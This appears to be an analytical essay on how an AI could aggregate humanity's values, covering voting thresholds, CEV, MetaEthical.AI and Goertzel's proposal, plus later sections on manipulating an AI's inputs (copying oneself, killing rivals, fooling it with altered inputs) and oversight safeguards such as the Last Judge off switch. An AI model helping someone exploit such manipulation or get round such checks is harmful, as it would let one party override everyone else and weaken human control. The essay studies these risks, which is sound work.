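The voting rule a group starts with can determine the rule it ends up with. In 2004 the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied groups that need a certain number of votes to change anything, including that number. In their model, people who expect to want change often prefer a low threshold, while those who expect to defend the status quo prefer a high one. They call a threshold *self-stable* if, while it is in force, no other threshold could win enough votes to replace it.

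Suppose five voters want the threshold for any change to be 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 votes respectively, and each likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite.

| Current threshold | Proposal | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Raise it to 4 | 3 | Passes |
| 4 | Lower it to 3 | 2 | Fails |
| 4 | Raise it to 5 | 1 | Fails |
| 5 | Lower it to 4 | 4 | Fails |

A threshold of 3 doesn't last, because the three voters who want a higher one can replace it with 4. A threshold of 4 survives, since neither proposal gets close to four votes. A threshold of 5 survives too, even though four of the five voters would rather have 4. So the same people with the same preferences end with 4 if they start from 3 or 4, and with 5 if they start from 5.

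The order of proposals can also matter. If both voters who favour 4 would rather have 5 than 3, a proposal to move straight from 3 to 5 would also pass, and the one voter who wants 5 could then block any move back.

Yudkowsky's idea of requiring compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules, would help here. Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions that have a separate threshold for amendments. If the five voters need only three votes to amend the threshold for other decisions, they end up with a threshold of 4 wherever they start, because 4 beats 3 by three votes to two and beats 5 by four votes to one. The group could then correct a poor first guess at the threshold, much as Yudkowsky hoped. But this works only because someone set the amendment threshold at three. If it had been five, the first guess would have stayed in place.

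Surveying the possible end points raises the same problem. An AI that checked every starting point would find that the group can settle at 4 or at 5. If it chose the end point that more people prefer, it would choose 4. If it required unanimity, it could not choose. The AI therefore needs a rule for judging the end points before it can use them to judge rules.

Yudkowsky could answer that this hardly matters, because a group can live tolerably well with either threshold. That is a reasonable defence if all the likely end points are good, but it is a weaker answer to the four voters stuck with a threshold they dislike. They could fairly say that whoever picked the starting point made the decision for them.

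### Rules that people would choose again

The threshold of 5 survived because it was hard to remove, not because people liked it. A more demanding test of a rule is whether people who used it to choose among several rules would choose it again.

Ruth, Sam and Tom could apply this test to their holiday. Each of the three scales they tried for their utilities led to a different city. If they care only about which city they visit, they will rank the scales as they rank the cities. Voting on the scales in pairs then produces the same cycle as before, so any scale they try will lose to another.

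A different problem is that a method can lose when it is used to choose between itself and another method. Of the hundred annotators who compared three answers, sixty ranked them A, B, C and forty ranked them B, C, A. Majority voting selects A, and Borda's points select B. Suppose the annotators use Borda's points to choose between the two methods, giving one point to their preferred method and none to the other. Sixty prefer majority voting because they prefer A, so Borda's method loses by 60 points to 40.

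Suppose someone adds a third method, which selects the answer with the *fewest* points and therefore gives C. The annotators rank the three methods as they ranked the three answers, and Borda's method wins with 140 points, against 120 and 40 for the other two. Whether they would choose Borda's method again depends on whether the list includes a method that nobody would put first.

In 2000 the economist Semih Koray applied this test to rules that turn rankings into a single winner, assuming that people judge a rule only by its results. He proved that if there are at least three options, and a rule treats the options alike and respects unanimous preferences, people will choose it again whatever their preferences and whatever the rival rules only if it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship passes because the dictator will always approve of a rule that delivers the dictator's favourite, so passing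 the test does not make a rule good.

The theorem is a weaker objection to a derived rule than it may seem, because an AI would be dealing with one population and its rule wouldn't need to pass for every possible one. Majority voting passes among the hundred annotators because sixty of them prefer A to anything a rival method could give them. People may also value a procedure for its own sake. But if they cared only about results, asking them which rule they want would not by itself resolve the difficulty.

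### MetaEthical.AI

Some designers derive part of the answer from people's minds and fix the rest. June Ku, who has a background in philosophy and programming, did this in a project called MetaEthical.AI. Instead of an essay, Ku wrote a computer program that defines the goal an ethical AI should have. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces the program, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It works roughly as follows:

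1. For each brain, the AI finds the set of beliefs, preferences and decision methods that best explains how the brain works, interpreting the person as rational where it can.
2. It identifies the person's higher-order standards, which they use to decide what to value and how to make decisions.
3. It simulates all the ways the person might continue from here and combines the values of these possible future selves. A future self counts for more if it is likelier, if it does better by the person's own standards, and if its values have not changed for unrelated reasons such as noise or bias.
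4. It translates the result from the person's own concepts into events in the world, so that different people's values are about the same things.
5. It applies a social welfare function to everyone's results, and the AI adopts the outcome as its goal.

Ku first tried to read people's standards directly from the brain and apply them, but decided brains are too messy for this. The program therefore combines values twice, once across each person's possible future selves and once across different people.

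In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku describes the social welfare function as choosing a "center of gravity" between people's utility functions. The discussion below the summary shows that these utility functions are ordinal and that the compromise depends on the distances between people's rankings, so the rule is in the same family as the Kemeny–Young rule. Ku doesn't argue in the summary for this type of rule over the alternatives. The obvious attraction of such a rule is that rankings don't require a common scale.

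But more than one formula fits the image of a centre of gravity. For the hundred annotators, the distance between two rankings could be the number of pairs they order differently.

| Group ranking | Distance from each of the sixty | Distance from each of the forty | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | **80** | 160 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 100 | **100** |
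| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 120 | 240 |

The Kemeny–Young rule minimises the total distance, which here puts A first. A physical centre of gravity minimises the total *squared* distance, which puts B first. Neither formula comes from the annotators' minds. Squaring gives more weight to people who are far from the compromise, so choosing between the formulas means choosing how much to protect those people.

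Readers of the summary found two further gaps. One reader asked how the AI would choose between a middling outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes, which a ranking of outcomes cannot settle. Ku agreed that people's rankings would have to cover gambles. But there are infinitely many gambles, so counting disagreements would require a convention for how much each gamble matters. Choosing that convention could be much like choosing a normalisation.

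The other gap concerned the list of outcomes. If everyone considers two outcomes equivalent and the AI merges them, the distances between people's rankings change, so the compromise can change too. The neighbours had the same trouble when they listed the orchard twice. To avoid this, Ku assumed that the AI already has the right way to divide the world into outcomes.

Another commenter questioned how the AI would recognise a distortion, since one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku defines a distortion as a change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own standards. This leaves more to the person than a designer's list of biases would, though the designer still decides that higher-order standards have the final say.

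MetaEthical.AI is therefore a fixed rule applied to derived values. Ku claims to be neutral about what people's deepest standards are. That seems right for the part of the program that studies each person, but it isn't true of the last step, which applies the same social welfare function whatever people think of it. If people wanted a different rule, the AI's goal might include adopting one, but the program would still use the centre of gravity to decide whether they wanted it enough. Ku hopes others will replace parts of the program with different philosophical theories, so a critic who likes the first four steps could keep them and change the fifth.

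### Coherent aggregated volition

Ben Goertzel's coherent aggregated volition avoids most of the extrapolation. The AI looks for a set of goals and beliefs that is compact, consistent and close to the ones people have now. This addresses his worry that an inconsistent person can be extrapolated in many ways.

The method still needs several decisions from its designer. Goertzel leaves open, for example, how to average the distances between the proposed set and each person's own. Suppose one candidate set is 1 away from nine people's sets and 10 away from a tenth person's, while another is 2.5 away from all ten. The first has the lower average, 1.9 against 2.5. If the designer averages the squared distances instead, the second has the lower average, 6.25 against 10.9. This choice resembles the disagreement between people who favour the largest total and people who would protect whoever does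 worst.

Compactness can also conflict with closeness. A short list of goals that most people share may leave out something that matters enormously to a few, while a list that includes everyone's concerns will be long and hard to make consistent. Someone has to decide how much weight to give compactness. People may have views about these choices, but Goertzel's scheme would average their beliefs about fair averaging along with their other beliefs.

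Both designs show that a designer can learn a great deal from people's minds without letting those people choose the rule. One advantage over CEV's approach is that critics can examine a stated formula before anyone runs it. But if the formula is wrong, people can change it only as far as the formula itself allows.

### Who counts at the start

Each of these designs starts from a particular group of people. MetaEthical.AI starts from adult human brains, which leaves out children. CEV starts from everyone alive, including children, and weights everyone equally.

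A commenter on Arbital's article imagines people proposing different starting points for the process. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive now, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants people weighted by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count everybody who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. These choices can change the result completely. Common estimates put the number of people ever born above a hundred billion, so under Dennis's proposal all the people now alive would together have well under a tenth of the vote.

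Arbital gives three main reasons for leaving animals out at the start:

- The designers could be wrong that animals matter in this way, and extrapolated humans can include them later if they do.
- Extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes. They might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other suffering animals.
- People disagree about animals, and the programmers have no particular reason to take one side.

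As the article acknowledges, the first two reasons would equally justify extrapolating only the people who contributed to the project. Including everyone else could also be a mistake, the contributors could include them later, and other people's extrapolated wishes might be horrifying. The case for counting all living people therefore depends mainly on the third reason, which is political. Living people can support the project, allow it to go ahead, or become angry with programmers who seem to be taking over the world.

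The dead are a harder case for Arbital than animals, because some of them, such as the early writer on machine intelligence I. J. Good, helped to make the project possible, and their wishes would probably be less alien. The article again gives a political reason for leaving them out, which is that they cannot complain. Some living people are just as powerless, but as further reasons to include them, the article says that they will be present in the future the AI shapes and that their relatives might take offence if they were left out.

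Even if the process can add a group later, whether that group ends up with votes can depend on whether it had them at the start. Suppose that, after extrapolation, 30 of 100 humans would give animals votes and 70 would not. If only the humans vote, the animals stay out. If 100 animals also have votes from the start and all vote to stay, they remain by 130 votes to 70. Both electorates are self-stable, like the thresholds of 4 and 5.

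One argument for starting with the smaller group is caution. A group that leaves someone out can admit them later, but those it admits by mistake are unlikely to vote for their own removal. However, this argument favours ever smaller groups, down to the programmers alone, so it can't explain why the process should start with everyone alive.

The commenter thinks that none of the proposed weightings is a strong Schelling point, an option that people would settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it. Equal votes for the living may be a stronger one than the commenter thinks, because they resemble the elections many people already accept. But ordinary elections exclude children and foreigners, and markets give more influence to people with more money, so Carol's view also has precedents in existing institutions. Arbital's proposal is a sensible compromise for people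 who already accept political equality, but it gives other people less reason to agree.

Weights could also depend on people's character. When someone suggested that a few people's vision might be better than the majority's, Yudkowsky said he strongly disliked weighting people by wisdom and kindness because it seemed to him like disenfranchisement. If extrapolated humanity wanted such weights, he would still require a majority to decide what wisdom and kindness mean. He thought that programmers who wrote in their own definitions would be taking over the world by proxy. He proposed instead to extrapolate everyone further in the direction they would consider wiser. This avoids ranking people at the outset, though equal votes in the first round still decide whether people are ranked later.

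Baum is most concerned about future generations. People tend to care less about events that are further away, so a process that starts with the living may give little consideration to people not yet born, although there could be vastly more of them. Including them from the start creates a measurement problem, because nobody can question or observe people who don't exist. Someone alive has to act as their proxy. If the unborn had most of the votes, their proxies would have most of the power, and the designer would have to choose those proxies.

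The choice of whose preferences to count can determine whether a group ever exists. Baum considers *posthumans*, people whom technology has altered so much that they are no longer human in the ordinary sense. He cites a poll in which a majority of Americans opposed a range of enhancements. If the AI counts only present humans, and they still oppose enhancement after extrapolation, posthumans may never exist. If it also counts the posthumans who might exist, their wish to exist could change the result. Advanced AI systems raise a different problem because they can be copied in large numbers. If each copy had a vote, they could control the result, but denying them votes for that reason would exclude beings that might deserve a say as much as humans do.

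Baum thinks questions like these can matter more than whether designers use a process or select an ethical theory in advance. A utilitarian AI that counts future people's welfare and a social-choice AI that gives future people a vote might both protect the climate and save resources for later. Two versions of CEV could differ much more than these two AIs if one started with people alive today and the other with everyone who might ever live.

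## Manipulated inputs and hostile majorities

Anyone who knows in advance how an AI will combine people's wishes has a reason to tamper with the inputs. Even if nobody does, the majority may want something that wrongs the minority.

Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys the ways to tamper. He counts as manipulation any action that changes a society's combined values so that the result suits whoever took the action. His examples fall into a grid:

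| | While designing the system | Once the design is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Draw voting districts to favour one side | (no separate method) |

The definition is broad enough to include good actions. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed who could vote. GCRI, the institute Baum directs, gives a much worse example on its web page about the paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. The page shows a ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria, with a larger circle for "yes" than for "no".

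Designers can cheat less visibly. The questions of who should count and how to measure their wishes have several defensible answers, so a designer can find the one that gives the result they want and then defend it on principle. Deriving the rule from people's minds doesn't prevent this, because a designer still writes the initial procedure for deriving it.

### False reports

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voters can sometimes benefit from voting dishonestly under almost every voting rule. Their theorem covers rules that turn any set of rankings into a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, then either one person is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or somebody can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

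Suppose one of the eleven neighbours who wanted the playground now likes the car park best, the playground second and the orchard least. Each neighbour votes for one option, and a tie goes to the option that comes first alphabetically. If everyone votes honestly, the orchard and the playground get ten votes each, so the orchard wins. If this neighbour votes for the playground instead, the playground wins, and they get their second choice rather than their last.

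Asking people for utilities instead of rankings doesn't prevent manipulation. Gibbard proved that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, the best thing for someone to report sometimes depends on what the others report, whatever kind of information people report.

One way around the theorem is to restrict the preferences people can have. When Ruth, Tom and Sam wanted to stay three, five and seven nights, they could have agreed to take the middle number. Ruth gains nothing by claiming to want one night, because the middle number is still five, and claiming more than five would only make the stay longer. Another way is to draw one person's ballot at random and follow it. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. But this is the random dictator rule, which gave a few fanatics so much bargaining power.

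An AI with accurate models of people's minds would not need to ask them anything, so they would gain nothing by lying to it. This protection comes from how the AI measures preferences, not from who chose the rule, so a designer who applied the equal-range formula to the same models would get it too.

Baum points out that people can fool today's machine-learning systems with specially altered inputs, so an attacker might get around this protection by misleading the AI about what others want. Yudkowsky wants to predict what extrapolated people would *decide*, but if they decided by voting and knew how the AI would count the votes, some might vote tactically. The designer could avoid this by having the AI use their preferences instead of their predicted votes.

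### Copying oneself

Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010) describes an attack that involves no lies. In 2045, Dr. Evil learns that a rival will start CEV in a week, giving every human equal weight. He can't build a competing AI in time, but he can scan his brain and store it as software. He makes a trillion copies, which leaves the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the total weight. Because the copies are nearly identical, he can compress them into the storage space of a few hundred. He gives each one a unique experience in case the AI would otherwise count them as a single person.

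Two copies would be enough to settle the neighbours' dispute. The table shows the totals for the orchard and the playground on an equal range, under different ways of counting.

| | Orchard | Playground |
|---|---|---|
| Before any manipulation | 10 | **11** |
| An orchard supporter makes two copies, and each counts as a person | **12** | 11 |
| The copies share the original's vote | 10 | **11** |
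| People with identical preferences count once | 1 | 1 |
| Someone kills two playground supporters, and only the living count | **10** | 9 |
| Everyone alive at an earlier date counts, including the two victims | 10 | **11** |

Some fixed rules are less exposed to copying. If a rule depends only on the utility of the worst-off person, adding copies of people doesn't change the result, since a hundred people with the same utility have the same minimum as one. Anyone using a rule that adds up people's utilities has to decide what counts as a person.

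Readers of the post suggested several remedies. One reader proposed giving less weight to minds that resemble others, so that all the Dr. Evils together would count for little more than one. Another compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a tiny sect would have almost as much influence as a major party. In the neighbours' case, this weighting would ignore the difference between ten people and eleven. A third reader warned that a uniform culture would count for little and people with very unusual minds for too much.

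A subtler version counts hours of unique experience. If Dr. Evil has lived for 300,000 hours, a copy with one new hour counts as 1/300,000 of a person, and a trillion such copies count as about three million people. That is a large improvement, but he could respond by running the copies for longer.

Another reader proposed that the AI should commit to killing all the copies of anyone who tried this, to deter people from making them. Wei Dai asked by what standard the AI would consider that a good policy. If the copies already had 99% of the weight, killing them would look terrible by the group's combined standard. The reader conceded the point. The objection also applies to any other remedy that the AI would adopt only after counting everyone, because the copies would help decide whether to discount copies.

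The programmers therefore have to deal with copying beforehand. The simplest way is to count only the people who were alive on some past date. One reader asked what makes any date fair. Choosing the year 2000 benefits groups that grew quickly during the twentieth century, while choosing 1900 benefits those that grew quickly before then. It isn't obvious why Dr. Evil's increase is less legitimate than theirs.

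Another reader answered that the law treats deliberate attempts to gain a larger share differently from ordinary births. But intentions can't be the whole test, as a third reader's example shows. A scientist who has never heard of CEV splits into trillions of copies to test a different hypothesis with each, planning to merge them afterwards. If CEV started before the merger, the scientist would outvote the rest of humanity without intending to.

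Counting only people who were alive on a past date handles both cases without anyone having to judge motives. The choice of date is somewhat arbitrary, but it changes the balance between groups much less than an open count could. The date must be before the plan is announced, or people could rush to make copies before the deadline. The first group could still choose to give votes to people born later.

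### Killing people and changing their values

Wei Dai later noticed that Dr. Evil could use an easier method and kill everyone who disagreed with him. Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI that will follow the combined values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the second country's values. The attack might also cause a nuclear winter that devastates both countries, but a government that expected to live under its rival's values forever might take the risk.

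Yudkowsky and Arbital both start from people now alive, which gives an attacker a reason to kill. Starting from the people alive on a past date would remove that reason, provided the AI also counts victims who have died since. The AI would have to infer the victims' wishes from surviving records, which would be less accurate than studying a living brain but better than rewarding the murderer.

Counting the population as of a recent date doesn't correct for older killings. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity if not for genocide, though imported diseases make the numbers hard to estimate. He thinks they tend to give more weight to nonhumans and future generations, so an AI that counted everyone alive today equally would undervalue both. To correct for this, the designer would have to estimate how many people would otherwise be alive and what they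 would believe, which would give them a lot of freedom to manipulate the result.

Changing people's values is harder to rule out than killing, because people often do it legitimately. A good argument and a propaganda campaign can both persuade someone to switch sides. CEV has an advantage here over a fixed rule that uses people's present wishes. If propaganda worked by spreading a false claim about a minority, the AI would correct the claim during extrapolation, and the hostility might disappear.

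Extrapolation offers much less protection if the manipulation changed what people care about. Someone raised from birth to value obedience might still want to be obedient after learning every relevant fact. Ku's program discounts changes in values that don't serve a person's own standards, but an upbringing can shape those standards too. A commenter on lukeprog's post imagined people multiplying their own utilities by 100. Extrapolation wouldn't correct this either, since those people made no mistake.

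Baum offers three tests for telling good manipulation from bad: whether society's existing decision process permits it, whether it improves the answers to who counts and how to count them, or whether it is right according to some independent ethical theory. Killing opponents fails the first test in a democracy that has outlawed murder. But if only living adults count, the second test gives no reason to object, because the victims are dead. In a dictatorship, whose laws don't come from its people, the independent theory might therefore be the only ground for objecting. Baum concludes that designers need an ethical standard that doesn't come from society's combined values, because the manipulator has changed those values.

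### When the majority is selfish

A selfish majority could cause harm even if nobody manipulates anything and the AI extrapolates everyone perfectly. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of humanity would turn out to be nice. The other 80% would selfishly protect themselves, but they might vote to let people do anything they liked with their own computers, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. No voter would be worse off except those who cared about the victims. The 80% might also vote to make the 20% grow up selfish too, or to exclude them from the process. Once excluded, the 20% could not vote to reverse the decision, just as women could not vote to end their exclusion from an all-male electorate. Yudkowsky accepts that CEV as he describes it could produce any of these results.

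Some fixed rules would have prevented the exclusion. Suppose that, on a common scale, exclusion lowers the utility of each member of the minority by 1 and raises that of each member of the majority by 0.2. The total loss of 20 exceeds the total gain of 16, so a rule that adds utilities would protect the minority. If each member of the majority gained 0.3, the total gain would be 24 and the minority would lose. A rule that put the worst-off person first would protect the minority in both cases, assuming that exclusion made its members the worst off. But neither rule would protect the beings inside the computers unless the designer had given them standing.

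Arbital raises the selfish share to 90% and weakens the minority's position further. In a parliament, a few people with a strong objection can usually defeat a majority that hardly cares. Here, the 90% would care a great deal. Their enjoyment of ruling over artificial people they were free to hurt would outweigh the minority's objection.

Arbital argues that the usual reasons for the project's contributors to share power would then fail. Being fair to the 90% would mean being unfair to the artificial people. The contributors would not be betraying their supporters, since by assumption the 90% had given no support. They also couldn't defer to a wiser process, because even after extrapolation they would regard this one as worse than their own judgment. The point about support is in tension with one of the article's reasons for counting everyone alive, which is that living people could have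 opposed the project and allowed it to go ahead.

### A judge who can only say yes or no

Yudkowsky's main safeguard is a person he calls the Last Judge:

1. The AI extrapolates humanity and predicts the outcome, but doesn't act on it.
2. One person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, looks at the prediction.
3. The judge answers 1 or 0 and can't suggest changes.
4. If the answer is 1, the AI goes ahead for good. If it is 0, the AI stops.

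He summarises the principle as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The judge can prevent a disaster but can't choose a favourite future. Programmers who could keep rejecting results could steer by elimination, so he limits them to about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives them roughly 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3). To stop them from learning anything else, Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

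A good future might also horrify the judge. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might welcome the end of slavery and still recoil from interracial marriage. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks inspect their AI's plan and reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. But if they had refused on principle to look, they might have missed an error that turned their world into paperclips. A judge has to distinguish moral progress from a malfunction, but may feel the same disgust at both. Looking could also be dangerous, because the predicted future might contain something that would manipulate the judge's mind.

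Yudkowsky was unsure whether the plan needed a judge, but he thought programmers should trust the AI without one only after showing that the AI was significantly better than they were at checking such a system. He also wrote that a "no" from the judge would leave humanity no worse off than before. That holds only if there is time to try again, and stopping could be the worse choice if someone else is about to finish a more dangerous AI.

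The judge's protection against a selfish majority depends on the judge's own values. A judge from the 80% might see nothing wrong with the torture, while one from the 20% would probably stop it but could not replace the result with a better one.

### A check by the contributors

Arbital proposes replacing the judge's opinion with the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. The procedure tries everyone's volition first, then a filtered version, and then gives up:

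1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as if there were no check. If any extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes the worry so that it can't influence the result.
2. The AI extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and asks whether everyone's result is acceptable. They can't edit it, and they must judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they would prefer the fallback.
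3. If they accept it, the AI carries it out.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote on the new result, and the AI carries it out if they accept it.
6. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

The fourth step has what the article calls poetic justice. Suppose Alice complains that the AI left out a part of her that would have ignored everyone else. If she thinks ignoring others is acceptable, she has no grounds to object when they ignore that part of her.

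Extrapolated contributors would understand an unfamiliar future better than a present-day judge would, so a merely strange result should shock them less. But both votes depend on the same method the AI used to produce the result. If the AI extrapolates people badly, it may produce a terrible plan and then wrongly predict that the contributors would approve, a mistake that a human judge could catch.

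The filter may also let through the people it is meant to stop. The 90% might respect every existing human's wishes and be cruel only to artificial people, in which case they would pass if "other people" meant existing humans. The AI would then produce much the same plan, the contributors would reject it again, and the AI would shut down. The shutdown would protect the artificial people, but everyone would lose whatever good the AI could have done. To get a better plan, the programmers would have to decide beforehand that artificial people count as others.

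The contributors might also be selfish. Since the check weights them by their contributions, a rich person could buy influence over it by funding the project. Contributors can only veto a plan, which limits the damage, but a selfish group of them would approve the majority's plan.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a forum post, goes further and proposes extrapolating only a small group, such as Nobel Prize winners. It argues that humanity at large may not turn out nice, and that the harm of leaving people out is tiny compared with what is at stake. It also argues that scanning seven billion brains would be difficult and that members of a similar group would conflict less with one another. The proposal would also exclude Dr. Evil's copies, since none of them has a Nobel Prize. But a commenter replied that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation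 already adds, and that great science is not strong evidence of good character. An attacker would also have far fewer minds to manipulate, and the post concedes that so small a group could fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

### Rights written in from the start

A more direct safeguard would be to forbid the AI from torturing anyone or taking away anyone's vote, whatever the majority wants. Yudkowsky refuses to include a list of such prohibitions in the first procedure. He argues that an AI can learn what an inalienable right is only from people who believe in it, because it isn't recorded anywhere else. If most extrapolated people don't share the belief, enforcing the right gives a minority power over them. He thinks programmers who did this would be taking over the world, and he would not want al-Qaeda's programmers to add their own list. He also doubts that he could write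 a list without serious mistakes.

The history of moral change supports his worry. Programmers in 1800 might have included an absolute right to property, which could have protected slave owners permanently.

The objection is that some protections should not depend on a forecast. A right against torture is meant to hold even when most people would vote to ignore it. Under CEV, a minority can count on that right only if extrapolated humanity is decent and the AI predicts its wishes correctly. If each condition has an independent 95% chance of being met, the chance of both is about 90%. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, and expects people to say afterwards that the first procedure should never have put their inalienable rights to a vote.

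His argument against lists of values is also weaker when applied to a few prohibitions. An AI that pursued only ten values would neglect everything else people care about, but one that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes with a single exception, that it never tortured anyone, would neglect very little. Prohibitions can still be wrong or badly worded. Under a ban on overruling parents, the child who needs a blood transfusion would die. But programmers would hardly be taking over the world if they chose prohibitions that people with very different moral views already accept.

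One such rule could be that nobody who counts at the start can lose their vote without their consent. The 80% then could not exclude the 20%, but the group could still change its other rules. This would leave humanity much more to decide than a full bill of rights would, so the case for including it seems stronger than Yudkowsky allows. But it would not stop the 80% from voting to make the minority's lives miserable, and it would not protect artificial people, who don't have votes to lose.

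Baum suggests a hybrid that could protect them. The AI would mainly maximise the total quality of everyone's experiences, and would follow society's combined values wherever that didn't significantly reduce the total. If artificial people can suffer, their suffering counts from the start, however the majority votes. The drawback is that the designer chooses a moral theory for everybody. Someone could also manipulate the hybrid by creating beings with an enormous capacity for pleasure, which the AI would have to put ahead of everyone else.
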